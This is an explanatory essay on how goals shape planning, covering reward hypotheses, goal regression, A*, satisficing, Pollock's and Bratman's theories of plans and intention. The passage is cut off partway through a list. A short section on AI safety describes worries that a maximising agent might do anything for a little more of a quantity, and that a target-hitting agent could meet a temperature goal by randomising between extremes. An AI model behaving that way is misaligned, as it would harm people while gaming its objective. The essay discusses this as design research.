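# How having goals shapes planning and instrumental reasoning

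## What is a goal, and how does it differ from a desire, a habit or a plan?

A goal is a condition or outcome that an agent represents and organises its behaviour to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers use goals to explain why someone acted, psychologists use them to predict what a rat will do when its food changes, and economists and AI researchers use them to work out what a rational agent would choose. Researchers in all these fields ask what an agent can do with a goal that it could not do with only wants, routines and a list of instructions.

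Suppose a woman is training for the Boston Marathon, and her goal is to finish it. This is a final goal if she wants to finish for its own sake. It is a sub-goal if she adopted it because it helps her reach another goal, such as raising money for a hospital. Philosophers dispute how sharp this distinction is. Her plan is an incomplete arrangement of future actions, which fixes long runs on Sundays but leaves the routes open. Tuesday's ten-kilometre run is a task within the plan. Her world model is her representation of what would follow from her actions, for instance that doubling her distance in a week would probably hurt her knee. Her horizon is how far ahead she considers consequences. If she considered only this evening, she would always choose the sofa over the run. The marathon is a long-term goal because she must take many steps to reach it. She may also have formed an intention, which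 is a commitment that settles what she will do unless something gives her reason to reconsider.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation: rest if the knee hurts, run long on Sundays, otherwise run short. The woman might have worked hers out herself or copied it from a coach without any planning. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI agents, describes planning as using a goal and a world model to produce a policy. It also describes the reverse, in which an observer who knows the policy and the world model tries to infer the goal. So a goal can outlast any particular plan for it. If the woman's usual track closes, her plan fails, but she still has the same goal.

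"World model" is a loose term in current AI research. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Here the term means any representation of what actions lead to, even a partial one.

### Goals against desires

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two properties that most formal accounts of goals try to capture: goals control rational behaviour, and goals are compositional. They do not offer these as a strict definition.

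Control means that a goal steers the agent towards actions likely to achieve it and away from others. The marathon runner eats better, keeps to her training and turns up at the starting line on the day. A desire need not affect what she does. She may long for another hour in bed every morning and still get up. A habit does affect what she does, but it may work against her goal, as when she drives straight home on the evening she meant to go to the track. On this account, a goal must be capable of overriding such behaviour but need not always do so, so she still has the goal if she once stays in bed instead of training.

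Composition means that goals combine with each other and with new knowledge, and that behaviour changes to match. If a runner training for a marathon adds the goal of avoiding injury, she still goes out to practise, but she lengthens her runs gradually. If she then learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she adds stretching to her routine. Her goals are the same, but she acts differently because of what she has learned, whereas a fixed routine would not adjust to the new information.

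Abel and Ho use the example of a rat and some cheese to show that the two properties conflict. In one situation, the rat's goal is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another, it is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has a best path. If the rat is given both goals together, a tempting shortcut is to blend those two paths.

Suppose the big cheese is ten metres straight ahead of the rat and, at the halfway mark, the blue cheese is two metres to the left and the pink one two metres to the right. The best path for the blue goal bends left and is about 10.8 metres long, and the best path for the pink goal is its mirror image. If the rat averages the two paths, the bends cancel, and it walks ten metres straight ahead without collecting either small cheese. The best path for the combined goal goes to one small cheese, crosses to the other and then heads for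 the big one, a distance of about 14.8 metres. Neither of the original paths contains the crossing, so the rat has to combine the goals before it plans. An agent that had kept only its two policies, with no record of what they were for, could not do this because it would have no goals to combine.

### Goals against habits

A habit can look exactly like the pursuit of a goal. A hungry rat might press a lever because it expects and wants a food pellet, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Adams and Dickinson devised the devaluation test, the standard way to tell these apart.

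Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual design. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without any lever pressing and follows them with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to reject the food. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days and keep their taste for the food. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets, because a rat that received them during the test could learn directly that pressing now produces something it dislikes. Without pellets, it can cut back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat cuts back, and a habit if it keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat.

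According to the textbook account, enough repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit, and many rat experiments fit it. Bouton's laboratory found that the predictability of the reward matters too. His group trained rats to press a lever while a 30-second tone was on, for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. Even after 66 sessions, with roughly 1,054 pairings of press and pellet, devaluing the pellet still reduced pressing, which indicates that the pressing was goal-directed. Experiments without such a signal can produce habits in about 360 pairings. Rats formed a habit if they earned a pellet during every tone, but stayed goal-directed if they earned one during only half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its result is certain. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed on either schedule, which he cannot fully explain. A change of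 surroundings or an unexpected reward could also turn a habit back into goal-directed action.

The evidence for the textbook account is weaker in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack right after eating their fill of it, while volunteers who had trained for one day pressed less. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, described five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of which used Tricomi's task. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more failed attempts, using a test in which pressing a key began to lower the chance of a reward. Volunteers with extra training reduced their pressing as much as the others did.

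Some researchers answered that the snack task builds habits so fast that a single day is enough. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, that many of the volunteers still wanted the snack. They used money instead of food. Participants earned gold bars and diamonds, then read on the screen that one of the two would now cost them money. Among the 107 people in the analysis, three days of training produced no more habit than one, and most people behaved in a goal-directed way. People who kept pressing for the costly item tended to be those for whom the devaluation had not worked, in some cases because they had misunderstood the announcement. The team found the same link when it reanalysed two earlier snack studies.

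A drop in responding on this test is therefore good evidence that the agent was acting for the outcome, but persistence is weak evidence of habit until someone has checked that the outcome lost its value for each person. Other experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite did find habits in people. Volunteers responded habitually when they had to answer very fast, and the same volunteers acted on their goals when they had more time.

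### Three ways to write a goal down

To plan for a goal, or to build a machine that does, someone has to state the goal in a definite form. The simplest form is a condition that is either met or not, such as "she has crossed the finish line". Classical AI planning programs take their goals this way, and conditions are easy to combine with "and", "or" and "not". But such a condition doesn't rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a standard teaching example, a small grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal square as fast as possible, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start have both failed, and the task gives no reason to prefer the harmless failure.

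A utility function fixes this by giving every outcome a number. Suppose the runner puts finishing unhurt at 10, finishing with an injury at 4, staying at home at 3 and dropping out injured at 0. If she thinks she has an even chance of finishing unhurt or dropping out injured, entering is worth 5 on average, which is more than the 3 for staying at home, so she should enter. The numbers mean nothing on their own, since doubling them all and adding five would not change any of her choices, including those between gambles.

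The remaining form spreads the numbers over time, and it is the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial which actions pay. The agent receives a number, the reward, at each step $t$, and the value of a policy is the expected sum

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Let each day of training cost the runner 1 and let finishing bring 1,000 after 180 days. With $\gamma = 0.999$ a day, the finish is worth about 835 to her today and training pays. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth about six millionths, and she stays on the sofa. The same reward can thus produce a patient agent or one that cannot look past next month.

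Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising such a sum. As a result, the field uses the word "goal" in two ways. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that it sometimes means maximising total reward and sometimes a concrete accomplishment, such as getting to the refrigerator. If the hypothesis is right, each such accomplishment can be represented by some reward.

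### What a reward can and cannot express

Abel and colleagues test the hypothesis with two characters: Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who does whatever maximises his reward. They ask whether Alice can always write a reward that gets Bob to do her task. The reward must be Markov, which means it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows). In one version, her task is a set of acceptable policies, and she succeeds if those policies, and no others, are optimal under her reward.

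When only one policy will do, she has an easy recipe, given in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022): pay +1 whenever Bob takes the action it prescribes and −1 otherwise. (Abel and colleagues note an exception. If two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, no reward can separate them.)

When several policies are acceptable, Alice may find no Markov reward that makes all of them best and no others. Suppose Bob lives on a grid and his task is to "always move in the same direction", so the only acceptable policies are always-north, always-east, always-south and always-west. If always-north and always-east are both best wherever Bob stands, then north and east tie on every square. A zigzag that goes north on some squares and east on others is then also best, though Alice wanted to rule it out. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov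 reward can only determine which actions are best in each state, and that any mixture of those actions is then also best. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy.

Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some combinations of environment and task admit no suitable Markov reward. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment has such a task, is too strong. In a world with one state and two actions, a reward can make either action best or make the two tie, and no other task is possible. Still, when the 2021 team drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, mostly with four states and three actions, some sets had no matching reward in nearly every setting. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The team also gave an efficient procedure that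 finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked the converse question: what must a goal be like for a reward to capture it? They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if the histories it leads to are, from some point on, always preferred. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, then captures the goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

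1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not allowed.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a gamble on those two exactly as good as the banana.
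5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and that factor depends on the step alone.

Conditions 1 to 4 are the classic ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and by themselves they guarantee a utility function over whole histories. They even yield a reward of sorts, namely the amount by which utility rose with the latest step. But an agent would need to remember its entire past to compute it. Condition 5 removes that need, because the utility $u$ of a history $h$ preceded by a step $t$ becomes

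$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the reward $r(t)$ depends on the single step.

Condition 5 allows a shared first step to shrink the gap between two continuations, but not to reverse their order. It fails in a two-state variant of the grid task, in which Bob must take a different action in each state. If he takes action 1 in the first state, he should take action 2 in the second, and vice versa, so the order of the continuations depends on his first action. Aversion to risk can break the same condition. Suppose that chance gives an agent 0 or 1, that the agent then picks 0 or 1, and that it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough. It should pick the opposite of what it got, so it has to remember what that was. Adding the relevant part of the past to the state fixes such failures, because a reward can then depend on it. But this can make the state space very large, since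 the number of possible histories grows explosively with their length.

Memory does not help with a goal that breaks one of the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals of the form "maximise this, provided the average of that stays above a limit". For example, a taxi might have to be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. A fast, wasteful way of driving breaks the budget, so it ranks below a slow one. But if each is mixed half and half with a very frugal way of driving, both mixtures may fit the budget, and the faster one then ranks higher. Independence forbids this reversal, because both ways of driving were mixed with the same third one. Completeness is the condition that philosophers are most likely to resist. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward rules out the possibility that two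 outcomes are incomparable, as some hold justice and mercy to be.

How a goal is formulated can affect planning, even when the preferences it expresses stay the same. Abel and Ho give the example of a person who could aim either to eat out less or to cook at home more. Much the same evenings would satisfy either aim, but "cook more" is probably easier to start with, because she can begin by thinking of a single dish instead of all the restaurants she might avoid.

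## How does a goal guide the making and choosing of a plan?

A goal can help an agent find a plan among all the things it could do, and choose between plans when it has found several. Goals are very useful for finding plans but much less useful for choosing between them, because two plans may both lead to the goal and still differ in the resources they use, their risks and their side effects.

### Working backward from the goal

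AI researchers usually describe a planning problem in terms of states, actions and a goal condition. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal condition is what must hold at the end. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal condition.

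Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described actions this way in *STRIPS*, for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Each action had a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and the program treated every other fact as unchanged. This saved a lot of work compared with an earlier program by Cordell Green, which needed an explicit statement that objects stay where they are when the robot moves.

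The philosopher John Pollock discusses a simple plan for feeding a cat. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, has three steps, which one could write out as follows:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the can | The can is closed | The can is open | The can is closed |
| Fill the bowl | The can is open and the bowl is empty | The bowl is full | The bowl is empty |
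| Put the bowl by the cat | The bowl is full | The cat has food | The bowl is on the counter |

At the start, the can is closed, and the bowl is empty and on the counter. The goal is for the cat to have food. Working backward, the planner looks for an action that would achieve this and finds "put the bowl by the cat". That action requires a full bowl, so a full bowl becomes a sub-goal. Filling the bowl requires an open can, and opening the can requires a closed one, which the planner already has. The planner therefore stops searching and carries out the three actions in the reverse of the order in which it found them.

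AI researchers call this goal regression. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, states it as a rule for his own planning program. The program looks for knowledge of the form

$$(A/C) \Rightarrow G$$

which means that doing action $A$ in circumstances $C$ is enough to bring about $G$. If the program wants $G$ and finds such a rule, it starts looking for a way to bring about $C$. Once it has a plan for $C$, it adds $A$ to the end.

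The goal makes the search much smaller. Suppose the cat's owner could do twenty things in the kitchen at any moment. There would be 8,000 sequences of three actions, and a planner that worked forward without guidance might have to try most of them. Nilsson and Fikes rejected this kind of search as impractical for robots. The backward planner doesn't search through plans that include washing a cup, because neither the goal nor any of its sub-goals requires a clean cup. If the owner wanted coffee instead, the same actions would be possible, but different ones would be relevant. Working backward helps less when a huge number of states would satisfy the goal, as with checkmate in chess.

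### Comparing the present state with the goal

While goal regression starts from the goal, means-ends analysis starts by comparing the goal with the present state. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built it into the General Problem Solver, a program they developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. The program looks for a difference between the two states and then for an action that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If it cannot take the action yet, it makes meeting the missing preconditions a sub-goal. After applying the action to its model of the situation, it compares the result with the original goal and repeats the process.

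Suppose the cat's owner wants to get the cat to the vet. The difference between her current situation and her goal is the cat's location, which driving can change. But she can't drive the cat anywhere until it is in its carrier, and she can't put it in the carrier because it is under the sofa. So she has the sub-goal of getting the cat out from under the sofa. She arrived at this sub-goal without considering any of the other things she could do in her living room.

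STRIPS used the same strategy and found the differences by trying to prove, from the facts of the current state, that the goal condition held. If the proof succeeded, the goal was achieved and the search ended. If it failed, the program used the unfinished proof to identify the missing facts, then looked for actions that would supply them. Nilsson and Fikes point out that an action found this way may belong at the beginning, middle or end of the plan.

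People appear to solve many problems this way. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argues that means-ends analysis can serve as a general description of how human thinking is structured. But people differ in how they solve the same problem and improve with practice, so he adds that each mental rule has a strength that can change. The goal alone would not explain why a driver who has made the trip to the vet fifty times plans it faster than one who has made it twice.

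### Searching by estimated distance

In the examples so far, any plan that reached the goal would do. A driver usually wants a short route as well. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, presented a procedure called A* (pronounced "A star"), which can find the shortest route without examining the whole map. For every town $n$ that it reaches, A* calculates

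$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the shortest route it has found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance from $n$ to the destination. On a road map, the straight-line distance is a good estimate because no road can be shorter. A* keeps choosing the town with the lowest total and looking up the roads that leave it. It stops when the town it chooses is the destination.

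Suppose three roads leave the driver's starting point, each to a different town (all distances are in kilometres):

| Town | Road from the start, $g$ | Straight line to the destination, $h$ | Total, $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| Burton | 40 | 75 | 115 |
| Carlton | 10 | 108 | 118 |

A* starts with Ashton and finds a 60-kilometre road from there to the destination, which makes the whole route 110 kilometres. It then stops without checking the roads out of Burton, since any route through Burton must be at least 115 kilometres long. The same goes for Carlton.

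Without the estimates, the procedure would have to explore towns in order of their distance from the start. It would begin with Carlton, although Carlton lies in the wrong direction, and go on to every town within 110 kilometres. The goal affects the search by determining the estimates. If the driver chose another destination, the road lengths would stay the same, but every $h$ would change, and A* would explore the towns in a different order.

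Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if the estimates never exceed the true distances. If the driver had overestimated the distance from Ashton to the destination, at 90 kilometres instead of 55, Ashton's total would have been 140. A* would then have tried Burton and might have accepted a 130-kilometre route through it without finding the 110-kilometre one. The three also showed that, under a further assumption about the consistency of the estimates, no procedure with the same information and the same guarantee can explore fewer towns.

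### Choosing between plans that may fail

Route planners can often treat the map as certain, but most plans are less reliable. Pollock points out that the plan for feeding the cat will fail if the cat is chasing a mouse, if it is comatose or if the dishwasher has frightened it. The list could go on forever, so no one could check every item before opening the can. People therefore look for plans that are likely to work, but a goal condition does not determine how likely success must be.

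Take the cat under the sofa again. Its owner has two plans:

- **Plan A:** move the sofa. This works 90% of the time and costs her 4 units of effort.
- **Plan B:** shake a bag of treats. This works 60% of the time and costs 1 unit.

Both plans aim at the same condition, that the cat is out from under the sofa, so the condition gives her no reason to prefer either. If she cared only about her chances, she would always move the sofa. If she cared only about effort, she would always shake the treats. To weigh one against the other, she needs to know how much the goal is worth to her. Pollock describes the usual way to do this: multiply the value of the goal by the chance of success and subtract the expected cost. If the goal is worth $v$, the two plans are worth

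$$A = 0.9v - 4 \qquad\qquad B = 0.6v - 1$$

The two plans are equally good when $v = 10$. If she only wants the cat on her lap and the goal is worth 5, plan A is worth 0.5 and plan B is worth 2, so she should shake the treats. If the cat has an urgent vet appointment and the goal is worth 20, plan A is worth 14 and plan B is worth 11, so she should move the sofa. If the goal is worth less than about 1.7, she should leave the cat alone.

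### Settling for a good enough plan

This calculation assumes that the owner knows all her options and can work out the value of each. Economists traditionally assumed this of everyone. Their "economic man" knows his situation thoroughly, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. In his 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon questioned whether real people and firms resemble this figure. He proposed that people set an aspiration level, which divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and accept an option that reaches it. This became known as satisficing.

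One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If someone offers her $16,000, she sells. She would rather have $25,000, and if she had both offers in front of her, she should take the higher one. But buyers often come one at a time, and she may have to answer this one without knowing whether a better one will come.

An aspiration level sets a minimum value for a plan, so that each plan again either meets a condition or fails it. The agent can stop looking once it finds a plan that meets the condition, much as A* can stop looking for routes once it reaches the destination. If the cat's owner wants any plan worth at least 10 on the day of the appointment, both of hers qualify, and she can use whichever she thinks of first. She might choose the one worth 3 units less, but she doesn't have to compare them. She still needs a sensible way to set the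 level, though. Simon suggested that it adjusts with experience, rising when people find good options easily and falling when they don't.

Some AI safety researchers have recently returned to aspiration levels for a different reason. They worry that a very capable agent built to maximise some quantity might do anything to get a little more of it, so they design agents that aim for a target instead. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected amount of something exactly equal to a given number. The target can't be "at least" that number, because an agent that maximised the amount would meet it too.

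Suppose such an agent should bring home four apples on average, and the market sells packs of three. It can buy two packs with a probability of one third and otherwise buy one, for an average of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 4$. In longer tasks, the agent calculates the lowest and highest averages it could still achieve after each action. It then randomizes between an action that would fall short and one that would overshoot. The designers have proved that this meets the target if the target is achievable and the agent's world model predicts correctly. These are strong assumptions outside a toy problem.

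Usually only a few policies maximise a quantity, while many hit a target. The designers see this as an advantage because it leaves them free to choose a safe policy, such as one that changes little else in the world. They also need the extra tests, because an agent whose only target was the pre-industrial average global temperature could meet it by randomising between an ice age and runaway warming.

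### Pollock's argument against looking for the best plan

The cat's owner could also shake the treats first and move the sofa only if that fails. If failing with the treats doesn't change the chance that moving the sofa will work, this combined plan succeeds 96% of the time and costs 2.6 on average. With a goal worth 20, the combined plan is worth 16.6, which is more than either plan on its own. So moving the sofa was the best plan only when the combined plan wasn't considered.

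In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that this is a general problem. He first argues that agents must choose plans instead of single actions. Suppose a truck driver has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver, each worth 10, in a truck built to carry one ton. Each trip costs 1, and carrying both metals at once causes damage of 6 on average. Taking both together is worth 13 and taking either alone is worth 9, so a driver who compares single actions overloads the truck. But making two trips, one for each metal, is worth 18, so taking the gold alone is a good action only because it is part of that plan.

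Pollock thinks it would also be a mistake for the driver to adopt whichever plan has the highest expected value. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose the delivery is worth 10, minus 2 for the trip to office 1 or 3 for the trip to office 2, so the plans are worth 8 and 7. The plans compete, because delivering copies to both offices would still bring only 10, minus 5 for the two trips. Office 1 therefore looks like the right choice.

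Now suppose that recharging the battery is worth 5. "Deliver to office 2 and then recharge" is worth 12 and still competes with "deliver to office 1", which is worth only 8, so by the rule the robot should not adopt the plan for office 1. It should not adopt the longer plan for office 2 either, because "deliver to office 1 and then recharge" is worth 13. That plan is in turn worth less than a plan for office 2 that includes recharging and another useful errand. Almost any plan has a better competitor that someone could construct by adding a step, so an agent that must reject every plan with a better competitor can hardly ever adopt one.

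Pollock argues that a rule against unrelated additions would exclude too much. It would ban such padding, since recharging has nothing to do with delivering documents, but it would also exclude the best plan for the truck, which combines two unrelated errands, taking the gold and taking the silver.

Another way out is to compare only plans for the agent's whole future, to which nothing can be added, but no agent could produce such a plan. Even if the agent distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no features, the plan would have to cover $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent could sometimes cover a huge number of situations with one instruction, but Pollock doubts that this would be enough in the real world.

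Pollock illustrates the difference between planning for everything and planning for what matters with a puzzle about 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy. A player has 300 turns. On each turn she can pay $2 to push a button that makes a robot arm try to remove one particular block, and she gets $100 for every block removed. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. She can also pay $1 between turns to look at the table. The people he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. It earns $15,900 on average. The player could reach more than $10^{743}$ states of knowledge, and a plan for everything would have to cover them all. People can ignore nearly all of these states because their own plan would never lead to them. None of the planning programs he had surveyed some years earlier could solve the puzzle.

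### What Pollock proposes instead

Pollock's solution is to judge a new plan by what it adds to the plans that the agent already has. He calls the combination of all the plans that an agent has adopted but not yet carried out its master plan. If $M$ is the master plan and $C$ is a possible change to it, the value of the change is

$$\mathrm{MEV}(C, M) = \mathrm{EV}(M \Delta C) - \mathrm{EV}(M)$$

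where EV stands for expected value and $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if the result is positive. If it has to choose between two changes, the better one is the one that adds more.

This gives the office robot a sensible answer. Adding the delivery to office 1 is worth 8 and adding the delivery to office 2 is worth 7, whether or not the master plan already includes recharging. If it doesn't, the robot can consider recharging separately. This also accounts for plans that affect each other. For example, recharging might normally be worth 5, but it would be worth almost nothing if the robot already planned to replace the battery in an hour. A change can remove plans as well as add them, so a truck that finds a cheaper petrol station can replace its old plan instead of filling up twice.

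In practice, an agent cannot recalculate the value of all its plans whenever it considers a new one, even one as small as making a sandwich. Pollock therefore suggests that it assume, until it finds evidence to the contrary, that a new plan will not interfere with the old ones and that their values can be added together.

Pollock calls this approach locally global planning and distinguishes it from satisficing. A satisficer who has found an acceptable plan is content with it, even if she later finds a better one. Pollock's agent replaces its plan if it finds a better one before the time comes to act, so it acts on the best plan it has found. This contrast holds for a satisficer with a fixed threshold, but less well for one who raises her threshold when good options turn up.

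A defender of expected utility has good answers to some of these objections. The truck driver goes wrong only if he ignores what he will do next. If he takes the gold now, he can fetch the silver afterwards, so taking the gold is worth 18. Decision theorists who study sequences of choices normally count the value of later actions in this way, as reinforcement learning does when it sums rewards. The defender can also say that the office robot's trouble comes from an unfair comparison. "Office 2 and recharging" should be compared with "office 1 and recharging", and then office 1 wins. The defender can point out, too, that Pollock himself compares master plans by expected value, so he has corrected only what gets compared.

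Pollock answers that the standard was supposed to be the best available option, and a real agent has no such option to look for. It may be able to keep improving its master plan forever. Even if a best plan exists, the agent could not know it had found it until it had finished all its reasoning, which may never happen. A defender of expected utility could reply that it determines which plan is best and was never meant as a method for finding that plan. This seems right. The office robot shows that comparing two of an agent's plans requires holding the rest of its plans fixed, which does not refute expected utility. But the agent must still decide which of the infinitely many possible plans to think about, and expected utility does not solve that practical problem.

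Pollock holds that goals are only a means of finding good plans. An agent could in principle generate plans at random and calculate the value of each, but it would almost never find a good one. A goal is a valuable state of affairs, so a plan that reaches it without too many drawbacks will probably be worth having. The agent starts from the goal, works backward to a plan and then judges the plan by its effect on the master plan. A plan can reach its goal and still fail this test, for example because it prevents the agent from reaching a more important goal.

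An agent may plan for a goal that it does not have yet. Pollock's example is a traveller in tiger country who packs a gun. He does not yet have the goal of escaping from a tiger, but he would acquire it if he met one. Suppose that surviving is worth 1,000 to him, that he has a 2% chance of meeting a tiger, and that the gun would raise his chance of surviving the encounter from 50% to 90%. Carrying the gun is then worth $0.02 \times 0.4 \times 1{,}000 = 8$, so he should take it if the extra weight bothers him less than that. A planner that responded only to its current goals would not pack the gun.

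### Steering towards a near goal and selecting a distant one

All these accounts treat planning as finding and comparing possible courses of action. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in February 2026 that this describes some pursuits better than others. His essay *On Goal-Models* proposes an idea he calls inchoate, that a goal can be thought of as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, similar to its model of how the world is. An architect may have a detailed idea of the cathedral she wants to build and how its parts should fit together, yet be unable to score a different cathedral or say whether she would accept a gamble between two others. A utility function would need to assign a number to every possible cathedral, whereas her goal-model describes one in depth, and she keeps changing her design in whatever direction brings it closer to that one.

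In Ngo's view, this kind of steering works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left or the right. A chief executive does something similar when she tries to keep her company growing steadily. But a high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far away to steer towards it, so he has to select a plan by asking how likely each one is to get him there. Many pursuits involve both steering and selecting. A dancer steers while she practises, but she first had to select a style of dance and then a piece to learn, just as the rocket needed a target before it could steer.

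Ngo takes the terms "selection" and "control" from the researcher Abram Demski, and a reader of the essay objected that he misapplies them. The student can't try out several careers and keep the best. He has to predict how each would go and commit to one, so his choice is control in Demski's sense. A dancer would be selecting if she learned six dances, performed them all for her coach and let the coach pick one. The objection is right about Demski's terms, but Ngo's observation about distance still holds. The rocket gets its corrections in time to use them, so it needs little more than the direction of its error. The student might not learn for twenty years that he chose badly, so he relies much more on his world model.

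Another reader of the essay described a way for a goal to guide behaviour without steering or comparing plans. A decision transformer is an AI system that learns from records of past behaviour, such as recorded video games. Its user specifies an outcome, such as the player winning, and the system predicts what a player in a record with that outcome would do next. This takes little computation and often works well, but the system does not always choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90 players took the road and half of them won, while 10 took the forest path and 9 of them won. The path is clearly better, but 45 of the 54 winners took the road, so a system that imitates winners will usually take the road too.

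Ngo suggests that there may be another layer of steering above both selection and the steering that fills in the details. He thinks the student's standards for choosing a career come from the student's efforts to maintain a picture of himself, such as "I'm successful" or "I'm a good person". The student prefers goals and plans that fit the picture, and he avoids evidence against it. When a reader asked where these pictures come from, one reply was that each has to fit the ones before it, and that the earliest grew out of what the person's brain happened to reward.

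## What does committing to a goal add to wanting it?

Once people have chosen a plan, they usually stop comparing it with other plans, although they could continue until the moment they act. A traveller who has decided to take the eight o'clock train stops comparing trains with buses and starts wondering whether she needs to book a seat. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this change in what people think about, and AI researchers turned the theory into programs they could test.

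### Intentions as unfinished plans

Bratman calls his desire to play basketball in the afternoon "merely a potential influencer of my conduct" (quoted in lecture slides on AI agents by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues, 2017). It has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes, he plays.

A very strong desire might also get him to the court, but an intention differs in how it affects his thinking before then. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a woman who plans to attend a meeting. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there. She could want to attend without doing any of this.

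A person's plans are usually partial. She may have decided to give a lecture in the morning and pick up her child from school in the afternoon, but not what to do in between. She may have decided to buy a book, but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. She has good reason to leave these gaps, because she can't foresee everything and many details about the distant future aren't worth working out now.

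Bratman holds that rational plans must meet two demands. The first is consistency, which means it should be possible for the woman to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, since she could use a card. The second is means-end coherence, which requires her to fill in each plan in time to carry it out. At breakfast she doesn't need to know where she will get the book, but if the shops close at six and she still has no idea at half past five, she has to find a way or give up the plan. Desires don't have to meet either demand. She can rationally want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to spend it at home.

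Her commitment does not extend to everything she expects to result from her plan. Driving to the shop will wear down her tyres, but she doesn't look for ways to wear them down, and if they don't wear down, she hasn't failed at anything. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff present a formal theory of intention designed to capture this difference. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.

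Commitment is useful because thinking takes time, and the world can change while an agent thinks. Suppose the woman faces ten yes-or-no questions about her day, which she could answer in 1,024 combinations. If she has already settled four of them, only 64 combinations remain. This helps only if the four stay settled, so her plans must resist reconsideration. Bratman's agent normally doesn't look for a better plan, whereas Pollock's switches whenever it finds one.

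An agent with unlimited time to think would not need to commit to a goal to reduce the time it spends deliberating. It might still have a reason to commit, because other people can then plan around its decision. Bratman counts this among the benefits of plans, along with helping a person organise her own life over time.

### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and his two co-authors turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, which became known as IRMA. The agent has four stores of information: its beliefs, its desires, a library of recipes for doing things, and the plans it has adopted. Suppose it is in the position of the woman who wants to read a certain book today, and has already decided to read it. Its reasoning goes as follows:

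1. **Means-end reasoning.** The agent looks for ways to fill in its unfinished plan, and finds that it could buy the book or borrow it from the library. It can do this at any time until the plan is in danger of becoming impossible to complete, and then it must.
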